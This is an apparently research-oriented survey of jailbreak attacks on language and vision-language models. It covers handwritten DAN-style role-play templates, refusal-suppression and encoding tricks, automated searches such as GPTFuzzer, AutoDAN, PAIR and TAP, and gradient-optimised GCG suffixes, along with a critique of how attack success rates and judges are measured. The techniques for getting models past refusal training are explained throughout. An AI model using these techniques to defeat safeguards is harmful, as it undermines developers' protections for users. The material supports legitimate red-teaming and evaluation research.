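# Gradient-based and template-based jailbreak attacks as baselines for multimodal red teaming

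## What is a jailbreak attack, and how is its success measured?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. The input may be text alone. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so a jailbreak for one may also combine an image with text. Researchers build jailbreaks mostly to test models, and a paper that proposes a new one usually compares it with older ones.

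The older methods are broadly of two kinds. Template attacks insert any request into a frame that a person has designed once. Gradient-based attacks use a model's gradients (the derivatives that show how a small change to the input would change the output) to search for text or pixels that work. Newer methods, chiefly VERA for text and VERA-V for text and images, instead train a generator that produces many different attacks for the same request. The case for the newer methods rests partly on beating the older ones, and that comparison depends on how researchers count a success, which is less settled than it appears from the published percentages.

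### Refusal training and red teaming

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it to respond acceptably. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. When the request is harmful, the preferred answer is a refusal. The model learns to refuse from examples, so it may comply with a harmful request in an unfamiliar form.

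Many developers also filter the model's inputs and outputs. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the model from these filters, because a test of a commercial service often measures both at once. The Claude and Gemini services tested in the paper had filters that outsiders could not switch off, so a failed attack may have been blocked by a filter, in which case the result shows little about the model.

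Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. Companies long did this by hand, but manual testing is slow and covers only what the testers think of, so interest grew in automated attacks. These attacks can also be used to train models. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a model against a continually updated pool of attacks made with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the standard method for appending gradient-optimised text to a request. GCG then succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% on a similar model without this training. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, fell only from 58.8% to 48.0%. Training against one kind of attack gave little protection against a different kind, so developers have a practical reason to want a variety of attacks.

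### How a vision-language model takes in an image

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, write the typical VLM as a single line:

$$y = \mathcal{M}([\mathbf{W} \cdot \mathbf{E}(i),\ t])$$

The vision encoder $\mathbf{E}$ turns the image $i$ into a list of vectors. The connector $\mathbf{W}$, also called a projection layer, maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model $\mathcal{M}$ then takes the resulting "visual tokens" and the text $t$ as one sequence and generates the answer $y$. Other designs combine image and text in more elaborate ways. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that the encoder is often taken ready-made from earlier vision work and still has its known weaknesses.

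Most of a VLM's refusal training uses text and takes place before the language model is connected to an image encoder. Li and colleagues tested how well this training carries over to inputs with images by giving several VLMs the same harmful instructions alone, with a blank image, and with a photograph related to the harmful subject. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, complied with 26.1% of the instructions alone, 54.1% with the blank image and 68.1% with the photograph. For Gemini Pro Vision, the rates were 0%, 23.3% and 30.7%. The blank image contains no information about the request, so the increase seen with it must come from the mere presence of visual input.

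Visual fine-tuning may be part of the cause, since it can overwrite earlier safety training. MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 share a base language model, but visual training altered that model only in MiniGPT-v2, which complied nearly twice as often with the photographs (43.9% against 23.5%). The two differ in other ways too, so this is suggestive at best. GPT-4V's rate hardly changed (4.8%, 3.9% and 7.2%), so the weakness was not inevitable in VLMs, even among these 2023 models.

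### Access, baselines and the older families of attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute gradients through it, while in a black-box attack they can only send inputs and read answers, like anyone using a commercial service. A grey-box attacker has partial access, for instance when a closed VLM uses a public vision encoder. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box, 4 assume grey-box and 9 mix access levels. Attackers can also optimise a white-box attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one, which is called transfer.

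A baseline is the method an experiment uses for comparison. The simplest baseline for a jailbreak is the harmful request in plain words. On one set of 200 requests, Mazeika and colleagues found that Zephyr 7B, an open model with little or no safety training, complied with 83.0% of the plain requests. Wrapping them in jailbreak templates collected from the internet raised that to 83.4%. Someone who saw only the second figure would think the templates were powerful, when they had added just 0.4 percentage points. Llama 2 7B Chat, which had heavy safety training, complied with none of the plain requests and 0.1% of the wrapped ones.

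*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides earlier attacks into template-based and gradient-based, with hybrids between them. Splitting each group again helps when comparing methods.

| Family | How an attack comes about | Access it needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | A person designs a text or image frame; each request goes into it | Black-box: the attacker only submits the input | Collected human jailbreaks; FigStep, which shows the request as a picture of text |
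| Template-seeded search | A program starts from human-written templates, alters them and keeps what scores well | Answers alone for some methods; others also need the probabilities the target gives to a chosen reply | GPTFuzzer, AutoDAN |
| Gradient-optimised text | An algorithm swaps pieces of an added string, guided by gradients | White-box, on the target or on a stand-in | GCG |
| Gradient-optimised images | An algorithm adjusts pixel values, guided by gradients | White-box, on the target or on a stand-in | Projected gradient descent, adversarial patches |

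The access requirements in the table limit which comparisons are possible. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, report AutoDAN results for open models but not for the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Some attacks also fit more than one row. HADES, the attack that Li and colleagues built after their blank-image experiment, combines a picture of text, a generated image and a gradient-optimised image. Later papers also use the name HADES for the set of test requests that came with the attack, which this report calls "the HADES dataset".

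### What the attack success rate counts

Nearly every paper reports an attack success rate (ASR). For $N$ harmful requests, which benchmarks call behaviours,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(y_i, b_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the target's answer to the attack on behaviour $b_i$. The judge $J$ is a person, a rule or another model that returns 1 if the answer counts as harmful compliance and 0 if it does not.

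The formula doesn't specify how many tries the attacker gets. If the target complies with probability $p$ on a single try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this chance is 98%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) critique a 2023 study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method drew 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got a single answer from its final string. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another.

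They then tried the simplest attack they could, sending each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are). For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The requests came from an earlier study that tested 17 jailbreak methods, also counting the best of about 50 tries. Its strongest method reached 88% on the same model.

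The two figures come from different judges, so the five-point difference is weak evidence of a real one. Many of the 160 requests were also harmless enough that answering them would break no reasonable policy, so the 83% is a poor measure of how dangerous the model was. It is still a useful baseline, because a method that gets many tries per request ought to beat the plain request given the same number of tries.

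### The two test sets

Most of the VLM comparisons relevant to VERA-V use requests from two sources. The broader is HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024 because papers were using at least nine incompatible test setups. They condensed the usage policies of four AI companies into a guide and wrote 510 behaviours by hand. They also tried to exclude requests that many people might make for innocent reasons.

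Of HarmBench's 510 behaviours, 400 are text and 110 come with an image. The text behaviours comprise 200 "standard" ones, which are self-contained requests, 100 that ask for copyrighted material, and 100 "contextual" ones that supply a passage of background. The standard behaviours resemble those in older test sets, which often ask for things that are easy to find anyway. One of the HarmBench team spent ten minutes searching the web for each of 20 behaviours from AdvBench, an older set on which the standard behaviours draw, and found what was asked for in half of them, but in none of 20 contextual behaviours.

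*VERA-V* (Liao, Lochab and Zhang, 2026) uses HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours and none of its 110 image behaviours. The experiments therefore test VLMs on requests that began as plain text and that the attack moves into an image.

The HADES dataset has 750 instructions in five scenarios: violence, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 produce 50 harmful keywords for each scenario and three instructions for each keyword. Every instruction contains exactly one harmful element, which a picture can show. This restriction suited their attack, which moves the harmful element from the text into the image, but it makes the dataset narrower than HarmBench. Liao and colleagues sample 100 instructions, 20 per scenario, to save computing time. An ASR near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way with 100 requests, and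 about seven with 200.

### How much depends on the judge

The oldest automatic method for judging an attack checks the answer against a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If the answer contains none of them, the attack counts as a success. This check takes little compute, but an answer can avoid every phrase on the list and still be harmless or irrelevant. When Mazeika and colleagues tested such a rule on ordinary, harmless paragraphs, it classified only 28% of them correctly.

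The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how long an answer the tester allows. One study found that this limit alone could shift the ASR by up to 30%, and it used a limit of 512 tokens (word pieces) for all tests.

Tan and colleagues measured how this affects reported results for GCG. They ran the attack ten times on each AdvBench request and scored the answers with both the phrase rule and GPT-4o.

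| Target model | Refusal-phrase rule | GPT-4o reads the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |

The rule adds about 30 points in both cases. It failed completely on a third, much larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, because that model writes out its reasoning and rarely uses the stock phrases. GPT-4o judged 4.0% of that model's answers harmful. The first two models are tiny by current standards, and the gap may well be larger or smaller on other models. Still, anyone reading a GCG result from 2023 or 2024 should first check which kind of judge produced it.

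Some, but not all, judges that read the answer do much better than the phrase rule. Mazeika and colleagues compared several methods with human labels. The phrase rule agreed with people 69.9% of the time, Llama Guard (a safety classifier from Meta) 66.9%, GPT-4 with a suitable prompt 88.4%, and their own fine-tuned classifier 93.2%. Their criteria count a clear attempt as a success, even if its code is faulty, but exclude replies that merely discuss the subject. An ASR on HarmBench therefore measures how often the model tried to help, and is weak evidence of whether the help would have worked.

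They also supply a second, less accurate classifier (88.6% agreement) for attacks that use a classifier during their search, so that these attacks are not tuned to the classifier that later scores them. Liao and colleagues likewise train with the second classifier and score with the first, and they add GPT-4o-mini as another scorer.

Because they print both scores, their tables show what happens when two respectable judges mark the same method. These are the results for FigStep on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM:

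| Requests | HarmBench classifier | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 200 standard behaviours | 13% | 30% |
| HADES dataset, 100 sampled instructions | 13% | 2% |

On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini labels 60 FigStep attacks as successful and the classifier labels 26. On the HADES dataset, GPT-4o-mini labels 2 as successful and the classifier labels 13. A reader can't correct for this disagreement by treating one judge as stricter, because the stricter judge is different on each dataset. FigStep's success rate is the same on both datasets when the classifier is the judge, but fifteen times higher on HarmBench than on HADES when GPT-4o-mini is.

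Liao and colleagues also average the two judges' scores, which gives 21.5% and 7.5%, figures that neither judge produced. The size of the disagreement varies by method. For the HADES attack on the same model and the HarmBench behaviours, the judges' scores differ by only 2.5 points (45.5% and 48.0%).

Chouldechova and colleagues show why uneven errors of this kind are worse than a merely inaccurate judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The ASR one should expect to see is then

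$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

A judge's errors can make one target look much safer than another when both are equally vulnerable, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. For example, attacks might succeed exactly half the time on each of two targets, and the judge might label about 80% of the answers from each correctly. If it catches 90% of the successes on the first target and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 60%. If it catches 76% of the successes on the second and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, the measured ASR is 46%.

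Judging errors can also bias comparisons between attack methods. Optimised gibberish may cause a model to give rambling answers that some judges mistake for compliance, which would inflate the measured success rate of gradient-based attacks relative to fluent ones.

Recent work has not settled which judge to use, and the results partly conflict. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time, and the refusal-phrase rule wrongly flagged 23% of harmless answers. That work uses Llama Guard because it raised the fewest false alarms. *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests attacks spread over several conversation turns, finds that Llama Guard marks many harmless answers as unsafe. It also reports that two newer judges differ by about 30% in ASR on the same models.

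*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews earlier studies and describes judges that reward completeness, politeness and formatting over substance, and that fail systematically when the material changes. That may be why a judge seems to perform well in one paper and poorly in another. *ShallowDefend* (2026) finds that all the judges it compares agree with one another only moderately, and recommends reporting several.

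Automatic grading can understate an attack's success rate as well as inflate it. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 answers without seeing the automatic grader's verdicts and counted 494 breaches, compared with 402 under the automated labels. The grader had read the answers but still missed successes. These figures do not describe answers in general, because most of the 618 were ones on which the grader had been split or had abstained, and a single annotator can also be wrong.

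Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers compare their judge's verdicts with human verdicts separately for each target and each attack method, and correct the success rates where the judge's errors differ between them. Jailbreak studies rarely report even the separate comparisons.

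## How do text templates work, and what does automated search over them add?

The oldest jailbreaks that papers still use as baselines are prompts that people wrote by hand and posted online. Most describe a scene or set rules for the conversation, and leave a slot for the request.

### The templates people shared in 2023

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that users had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, on Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, which came from 803 accounts. Most of the writers were probably amateurs, since 79% of the accounts posted only one jailbreak. But 28 accounts kept working on their prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord user shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

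Many of the prompts were edited copies of one another. Grouping them by textual similarity gave 131 families, of which only 11 had nine or more members. The earliest large family, also the most widely spread, casts the model as DAN (short for "do anything now"), a character free of all rules. In other families, the user claims special authority over the model, sets the conversation in an invented world, or requests two characters who give opposite answers. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary prompt, but longer templates did not work significantly better.

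Shen and colleagues tested five templates from each of the 11 large families with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the questions without a template, 68.5% on average with one, and 99.8% with the best template.

The rate without a template is high because the categories included legal advice, financial advice and political lobbying, which the model mostly answered anyway. Templates raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7% for questions about illegal activity. They lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6% for political lobbying, partly because some templates gave the model a role so narrow or lurid that it declined ordinary requests.

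### Two explanations of why templates work

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that safety training can fail through competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. Most later papers cite this explanation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. A template can make refusing conflict with the other two. Role-play templates do this with dense instructions about staying in character. Other templates dictate an agreeable opening for the answer or forbid common refusal phrases. Wei and colleagues suggest that a dictated opening works because the model follows the harmless-looking instruction, and a refusal after an agreeable opening would be unlikely in the text it saw during pretraining.

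Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request written in a form it never learned to refuse. This explains why a template can work by encoding the request, disguising or splitting its sensitive words, translating it, asking for an unusual output format, or burying it among unrelated instructions.

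Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a plain-request control, on 32 requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. They labelled the answers by hand. Some of the methods came in pairs that differed in a single feature, which makes them a better test of the explanations than the overall success rates. GPT-4 gave these results:

| What the attacker sent | Requests answered, of 32 |
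|---|---|
| The plain request | 1 |
| An instruction to open the answer agreeably | 7 |
| An instruction to open with a neutral greeting | 2 |
| Rules that exclude the usual language of refusal | 8 |
| The same rules reversed | 0 |
| Request and answer both in an encoding | 11 |
| Only the request in the encoding | 3 |

The reversed rules are about as long and as forcefully worded as the originals, so the difference of eight must come from the content of the rules. The gap between the two openings is in the predicted direction, but with so few requests it could still be chance.

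The encoded request also shows how a more capable model can be easier to attack. GPT-3.5 answered only 3% of the requests in this form, mostly because it could not read them, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could read them, but its safety training had not kept up with that ability. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve either problem by itself. A larger model can follow more kinds of input, all of which safety training has to cover. The conflict between objectives comes from the training method, which for OpenAI's models of the time explicitly penalised drifting too far from the original language model, even while teaching the model to refuse.

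These explanations are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data of the models they tested, and they say their confirmation is indirect. The most successful attack in the study, which got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests, combined methods of both kinds, so its success can't show which weakness mattered more. The two explanations are also loose enough to fit nearly any jailbreak after the fact, since a successful prompt will usually either put pressure on the model or be unfamiliar to it.

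Later work mostly builds on the two explanations without confirming or refuting them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the specific causes are still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) takes up mismatched generalisation and examines whether techniques that a model resists individually succeed when combined.

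*From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both explanations to models that accept images. Mismatched generalisation seems to fit those models well. Li and colleagues found that even a blank image raised compliance, and text-only safety training had never covered inputs that include an image.

In their survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead describe jailbreaks as a form of hallucination. They argue that no training can fully remove it because training data is always incomplete and language is always ambiguous. That may explain why a model's error rate never reaches zero, but it doesn't explain why one template should succeed far more often than another.

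### How templates age

Templates that worked in the spring of 2023 often failed by the end of the year. Two studies measured this on the same two GPT-3.5 versions, released in June and November 2023.

| Study | Version | Bare request | Handwritten templates, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | June | 41.3% | 67.1% |
| Shen and colleagues | November | 41.6% | 10.3% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | June | 21.3% | 24.5% |
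| Mazeika and colleagues | November | 33.0% | 2.8% |

In both studies, the November version answered the bare request far more often than the same request inside a template, so an attacker would usually have done better without the template.

*VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reprints Mazeika and colleagues' figures as baselines for its own method. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model with light safety training, the templates still help, succeeding 39.0% of the time compared with 24.3% for the bare request. On the November GPT-3.5, the templates succeed 2.8% of the time and the bare request 33.0%. Across all eight target models, the templates average 17.1% and the bare requests 18.9%, so the templates, listed as "human jailbreaks", are on average a weaker baseline for a new attack than asking directly.

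The most natural explanation is that developers patched the model against these templates, which were public and as easy for developers to collect as for researchers. Shen and colleagues found good evidence for this. When they put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into the templates that no longer worked, the November model refused those too. The questions contained nothing to refuse, so the model must have been reacting to the templates.

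Claude v1.3 behaved similarly earlier in 2023. Wei and colleagues found that role-play templates taken from a sharing site succeeded on none of the 32 requests, and that Claude also refused a harmless control request when it was placed inside them. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. One of those templates succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4.

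Whatever OpenAI did seems to have been tied closely to the templates' known wording. When Shen and colleagues reworded the templates, the success rate of the most effective one rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The same holds for Claude v1.3, which refused all the role-play attacks but complied with every request under at least one of 28 attacks.

OpenAI did not announce what it had changed, and the measurements can't distinguish a filter in front of the model from new training. Mazeika and colleagues believed that the interface they used had no filter, while Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard. The November version was a new model and may have differed in many other ways. But a general increase in caution is an unlikely cause, since neither study found that the new version refused more of the bare requests.

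The two studies are also not fully independent, because Mazeika and colleagues took their templates from Shen and colleagues' collection. Their agreement therefore concerns only one body of text. The contrast between Vicuna and GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about the effect of age, since they are different models from different makers and no one was updating Vicuna in response to new jailbreaks.

The rates for handwritten templates in the table above are averages over many texts. Mazeika and colleagues define the success rate as the share of all test inputs that work, so handwritten templates can have a low rate even if one or two of them work very well. Shen and colleagues sampled 129 templates from the smaller families, and three still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version, presumably because developers had never noticed them.

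### Searching from templates: GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN

Small changes can make a failed template work again, and a program can try those changes automatically. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) starts from this idea. One template worked on an early version of ChatGPT and failed on the next, but adding some text made it work on both. Writing such variants by hand takes skill and time, has to be repeated for every new model, and misses any variants the writer does not think of.

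GPTFuzzer is based on fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs until something breaks. It starts with a pool of human-written templates, called seeds. In each round, the program picks a seed, has a language model alter it, inserts a harmful request, and sends the result to the target. If a second model judges the attack successful, the program adds the new template to the pool; otherwise it discards the template. The program needs only the target's answers, so it works on commercial services.

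Choosing the seed involves a trade-off between templates that have done well and templates that have had little chance. One of the selection rules that Yu and colleagues tried scores each seed as

$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the seed's average reward so far, $n$ the number of times the program has chosen it, $N$ the total number of rounds and $c$ a constant. The second term is large for neglected seeds and shrinks as the program uses them. Yu and colleagues found that this rule can still fix on an early success and go on producing descendants of it, so they replaced it with a tree search that spreads its attempts more widely. Any search that rewards success and starts from a few known texts will have some tendency to stay near them.

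*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a genetic algorithm to search for jailbreak prompts. A language model first rewrites one handwritten jailbreak into many versions. The algorithm scores each version, keeps the top scorers unchanged, and creates the rest of the next generation of prompts by exchanging sentences between promising prompts and rewording some of the results. It also moves words that occur in high-scoring prompts into others.

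The main difference from GPTFuzzer lies in the score. AutoDAN does not ask a judge whether the answer was harmful. It measures how likely the target is to begin its answer with a fixed, agreeable opening. For a jailbreak text $J$, a request $Q$ and an opening made up of the tokens $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_J = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(r_j \mid J, Q, r_1,\dots,r_{j-1})$$

A lower loss means a more probable opening. The loss guides the search much more finely than a success-or-failure label would, because it distinguishes a prompt that nearly worked from one that never came close. GCG uses the same loss but computes its gradients, which AutoDAN does not.

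AutoDAN stops when the target's answer contains no phrase from a list of common refusals, or when it runs out of rounds. Such lists misjudge many answers, so the search may stop at a prompt that got a harmless reply. A separate judge is therefore needed to decide whether the attack succeeded.

Papers disagree on how to classify AutoDAN. Lochab and colleagues list it as a black-box method, and so does *NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which uses "black-box" for attacks in which a language model writes or disguises the prompt. But the loss above requires the probability that the target assigns to each token of a chosen reply, which most chat services don't provide, although a few reveal part of it. This limitation shows in Lochab and colleagues' results, which include AutoDAN among the black-box baselines but give no figure for it on GPT-3.5 or Gemini Pro. "Gradient-free"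 would be a more accurate description. An unrelated attack from the same year, also called AutoDAN, does use gradients.

"Template attack" is also now a broad term. Chen and colleagues use it to include methods that combine and rewrite templates automatically, and methods that turn the request into code or cipher. Readers therefore need to know whether a claim to have beaten template attacks refers to a fixed text from early 2023, an active search, or something in between.

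### Searching without templates: PAIR and TAP

PAIR and TAP use a second language model, the attacker, instead of a pool of seeds, and they need only answers from the target. The attacker receives the harmful goal and writes a prompt. If the target refuses, the attacker can use the target's answer to write the next prompt. PAIR revises its prompt repeatedly, while TAP arranges the attempts as a tree so that it can develop several versions and continue from the more promising ones.

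They still depend on human ideas, because a person writes the attacker model's instructions. But these instructions aren't sent to the target, so a developer can't block them by recognising their wording.

Mazeika and colleagues ran AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP on HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, so the three attacks can be compared with the plain request and the fixed templates. R2D2 in this table is the model they trained against GCG.

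| Target model | Bare request | Human templates, average | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 24.3% | 39.0% | 66.0% | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 39.0% | 39.2% | 71.0% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| R2D2 | 14.2% | 13.6% | 17.0% | 48.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 33.0% | 2.8% | – | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 18.0% | 12.1% | – | 35.1% | 38.8% |

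Automated search adds a lot on weakly defended models. AutoDAN scores 27 points higher than the average human template on Vicuna and 32 points higher on Orca 2. Part of this advantage comes from picking a good prompt for each request, whereas the human average includes all the bad templates. On Llama 2, neither the human templates nor AutoDAN achieves anything.

PAIR and TAP do worse than AutoDAN on the easy targets and better on the hard ones. The difference is clearest on R2D2. On Zephyr 7B, a comparable model without the GCG training, AutoDAN succeeded 75.0% of the time and TAP 66.5%. On R2D2, AutoDAN's success rate was 58 points lower, while TAP's was less than six points lower. Unlike TAP, AutoDAN starts from human templates and guides its search by the probability of agreeable openings. This may explain its larger drop, because the templates' own success rate also fell, from 66.0% to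 13.6%, and the training made agreeable openings less likely.

On the November GPT-3.5, PAIR's 35.0% is only two points above asking directly, well within the margin of error for 400 requests. This may understate how well PAIR works. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed models that some attacks normally use as attacker or judge with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and they warn that this can make the attacks less effective. A variant of TAP reached 47.5% on GPT-3.5 using prompts developed against GPT-4, with GPT-4 also as the judge.

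### What happens when the working seeds are removed

GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN start from known jailbreak prompts. Some of these may succeed unchanged, and their success can then be wrongly credited to the search. To separate the two contributions, Lochab and colleagues ran each method twice on 50 HarmBench behaviours with Vicuna 7B as the target, once with its normal seeds and once with only the seeds that could not jailbreak the target unaided. They compared both versions with VERA, which trains a small model to write attacks and uses no seed templates. Each method could produce 100 prompts per behaviour.

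With their normal seeds, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN were both slightly ahead of VERA. Without the working seeds, both fell below it.

The drop shows that on this model a good part of the two methods' success came from the collection of templates, and that the search contributed less than the headline rate implied. Rates measured with a full set of seeds will therefore overestimate success on a new model if its developer has blocked the well-known templates, as seems to have happened with GPT-3.5 in November 2023.

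The test can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Vicuna is an extreme case because the average human template succeeds there on 47.5% of the standard behaviours. Removing every seed that works must therefore take out a large and unusually good part of the pool, leaving only the worst templates. A real patch would miss some working templates, which would make it easier to get around than the test's filter. It would probably also block close variants of those it caught, which Lochab and colleagues' procedure leaves to the search, and that would make it harder to get around. The test also covers only one model and 50 requests, too few for a slight lead in either direction to be reliable.

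Yu and colleagues report a finding that appears to contradict this result: GPTFuzzer exceeded 90% success against ChatGPT and Llama 2 even when it began only with templates that had failed. If so, search can succeed largely without effective starting templates, at least when it has enough attempts. But when Lochab and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on 50 requests from AdvBench, it succeeded on only 12% against Llama 2 7B Chat and on 100% against Vicuna. VERA scored 16% against Llama 2 and 86% against Vicuna.

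The gap between 12% and more than 90% for GPTFuzzer on models of the same family is too large to be chance. Differences in the number of attempts, the requests, the exact model and the judge, which was a keyword rule in the AdvBench test, could each explain part of it. Until someone runs both set-ups side by side, the safest reading is that GPTFuzzer depends on its seeds when attempts are few, and that nobody has established how far extra attempts make up for poor seeds.

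Lochab and colleagues' second piece of evidence for VERA's independence is weaker. They measured how many short runs of words each method's attacks shared with its starting text, and VERA's attacks shared the least. The starting text was the set of seed templates for GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, but for VERA it was the instruction given to the attacker model. An instruction to write a jailbreak differs in kind from a jailbreak, so the overlap would probably be small even if VERA's attacks closely resembled well-known templates. Comparing VERA's attacks with the same seed templates would have been a fairer test.

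### The case for keeping templates

Templates date quickly, but they have advantages as a baseline. A fixed template takes almost no computing to run because it needs no optimisation, whereas gradient methods can take many minutes of computing for a single request. Templates also need no access to the model's weights, and they are what the public actually uses. The people behind Shen and colleagues' 803 accounts had no access to gradients. A service that can be jailbroken with text from a public forum has a more urgent problem than one that only a specialist can jailbreak.

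A person can read a template and see how it is meant to work, which makes a failed defence easier to diagnose. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-play prompts they had collected but answered 38% of the encoded requests. From this pattern, Anthropic could tell which kind of input its safety training had missed. A developer can learn much less from an optimised string of symbols.

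A fixed text is also the same for every model, so it is useful for comparing versions over time. The collapse between June and November 2023 was visible only because both studies sent the new version the same prompts as the old. A search method adapts to each target, so its success rate depends on the luck and budget of the search as well as the strength of the model's defences.

These advantages hold only if papers report the baseline properly. The reader needs the success rate of the bare request next to that of the templates, the date of the templates, and whether the reported figure is the average across templates or the result for the best one. The 55 templates that Shen and colleagues tried on the November version of GPT-3.5 had an average success rate of 10.3%, while the best reached 47.7%.

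## How does a gradient-based suffix attack find its text?

A suffix attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens optimised using a model's gradients. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method, GCG, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They built it almost entirely from techniques that other researchers had developed for other purposes.

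### Why text is hard to optimise

Gradients work well for images because a slightly brighter pixel is still valid, so an attacker can take many small steps in the direction the gradient indicates. Text doesn't allow small steps because a model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens with nothing in between.

The model's first layer turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and the later layers can process any vector of the right length, including those that fall between token embeddings. An attacker with the weights can therefore optimise the vectors directly and ignore the vocabulary. Zou and colleagues found such attacks relatively easy to construct, but the resulting vectors typically match no real tokens, so they cannot be entered into a public chat service that accepts only text.

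If the program rounds the vectors to real tokens only once, at the end, it loses most of the benefit of optimizing them, as Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) note in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*. If it rounds after every step, the search can stall, because a small step away from one token often rounds back to it.

An attack can't try every possible suffix, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. Even changing a single token of the current suffix gives about 640,000 candidates, and scoring each one takes a run of the model.

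### The methods that came before

The way round this problem starts from how a token enters the model. It is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. The model's arithmetic would also work with fractions in those places, so the loss (the number the search tries to change) has a gradient with respect to every entry. For a swap of token $a$ for token $b$, the gradient gives the estimate

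$$\mathcal{L}(b) - \mathcal{L}(a) \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e^{(a)}}$$

where $e^{(b)}$ is the entry for token $b$. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used this estimate in *HotFlip* to find the single character whose replacement would most confuse a text classifier. One forward and one backward pass through the model (the backward pass computes the gradients) cover every possible swap at once. The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from $a$ to $b$, which is often wrong, because replacing a whole token is a large change.

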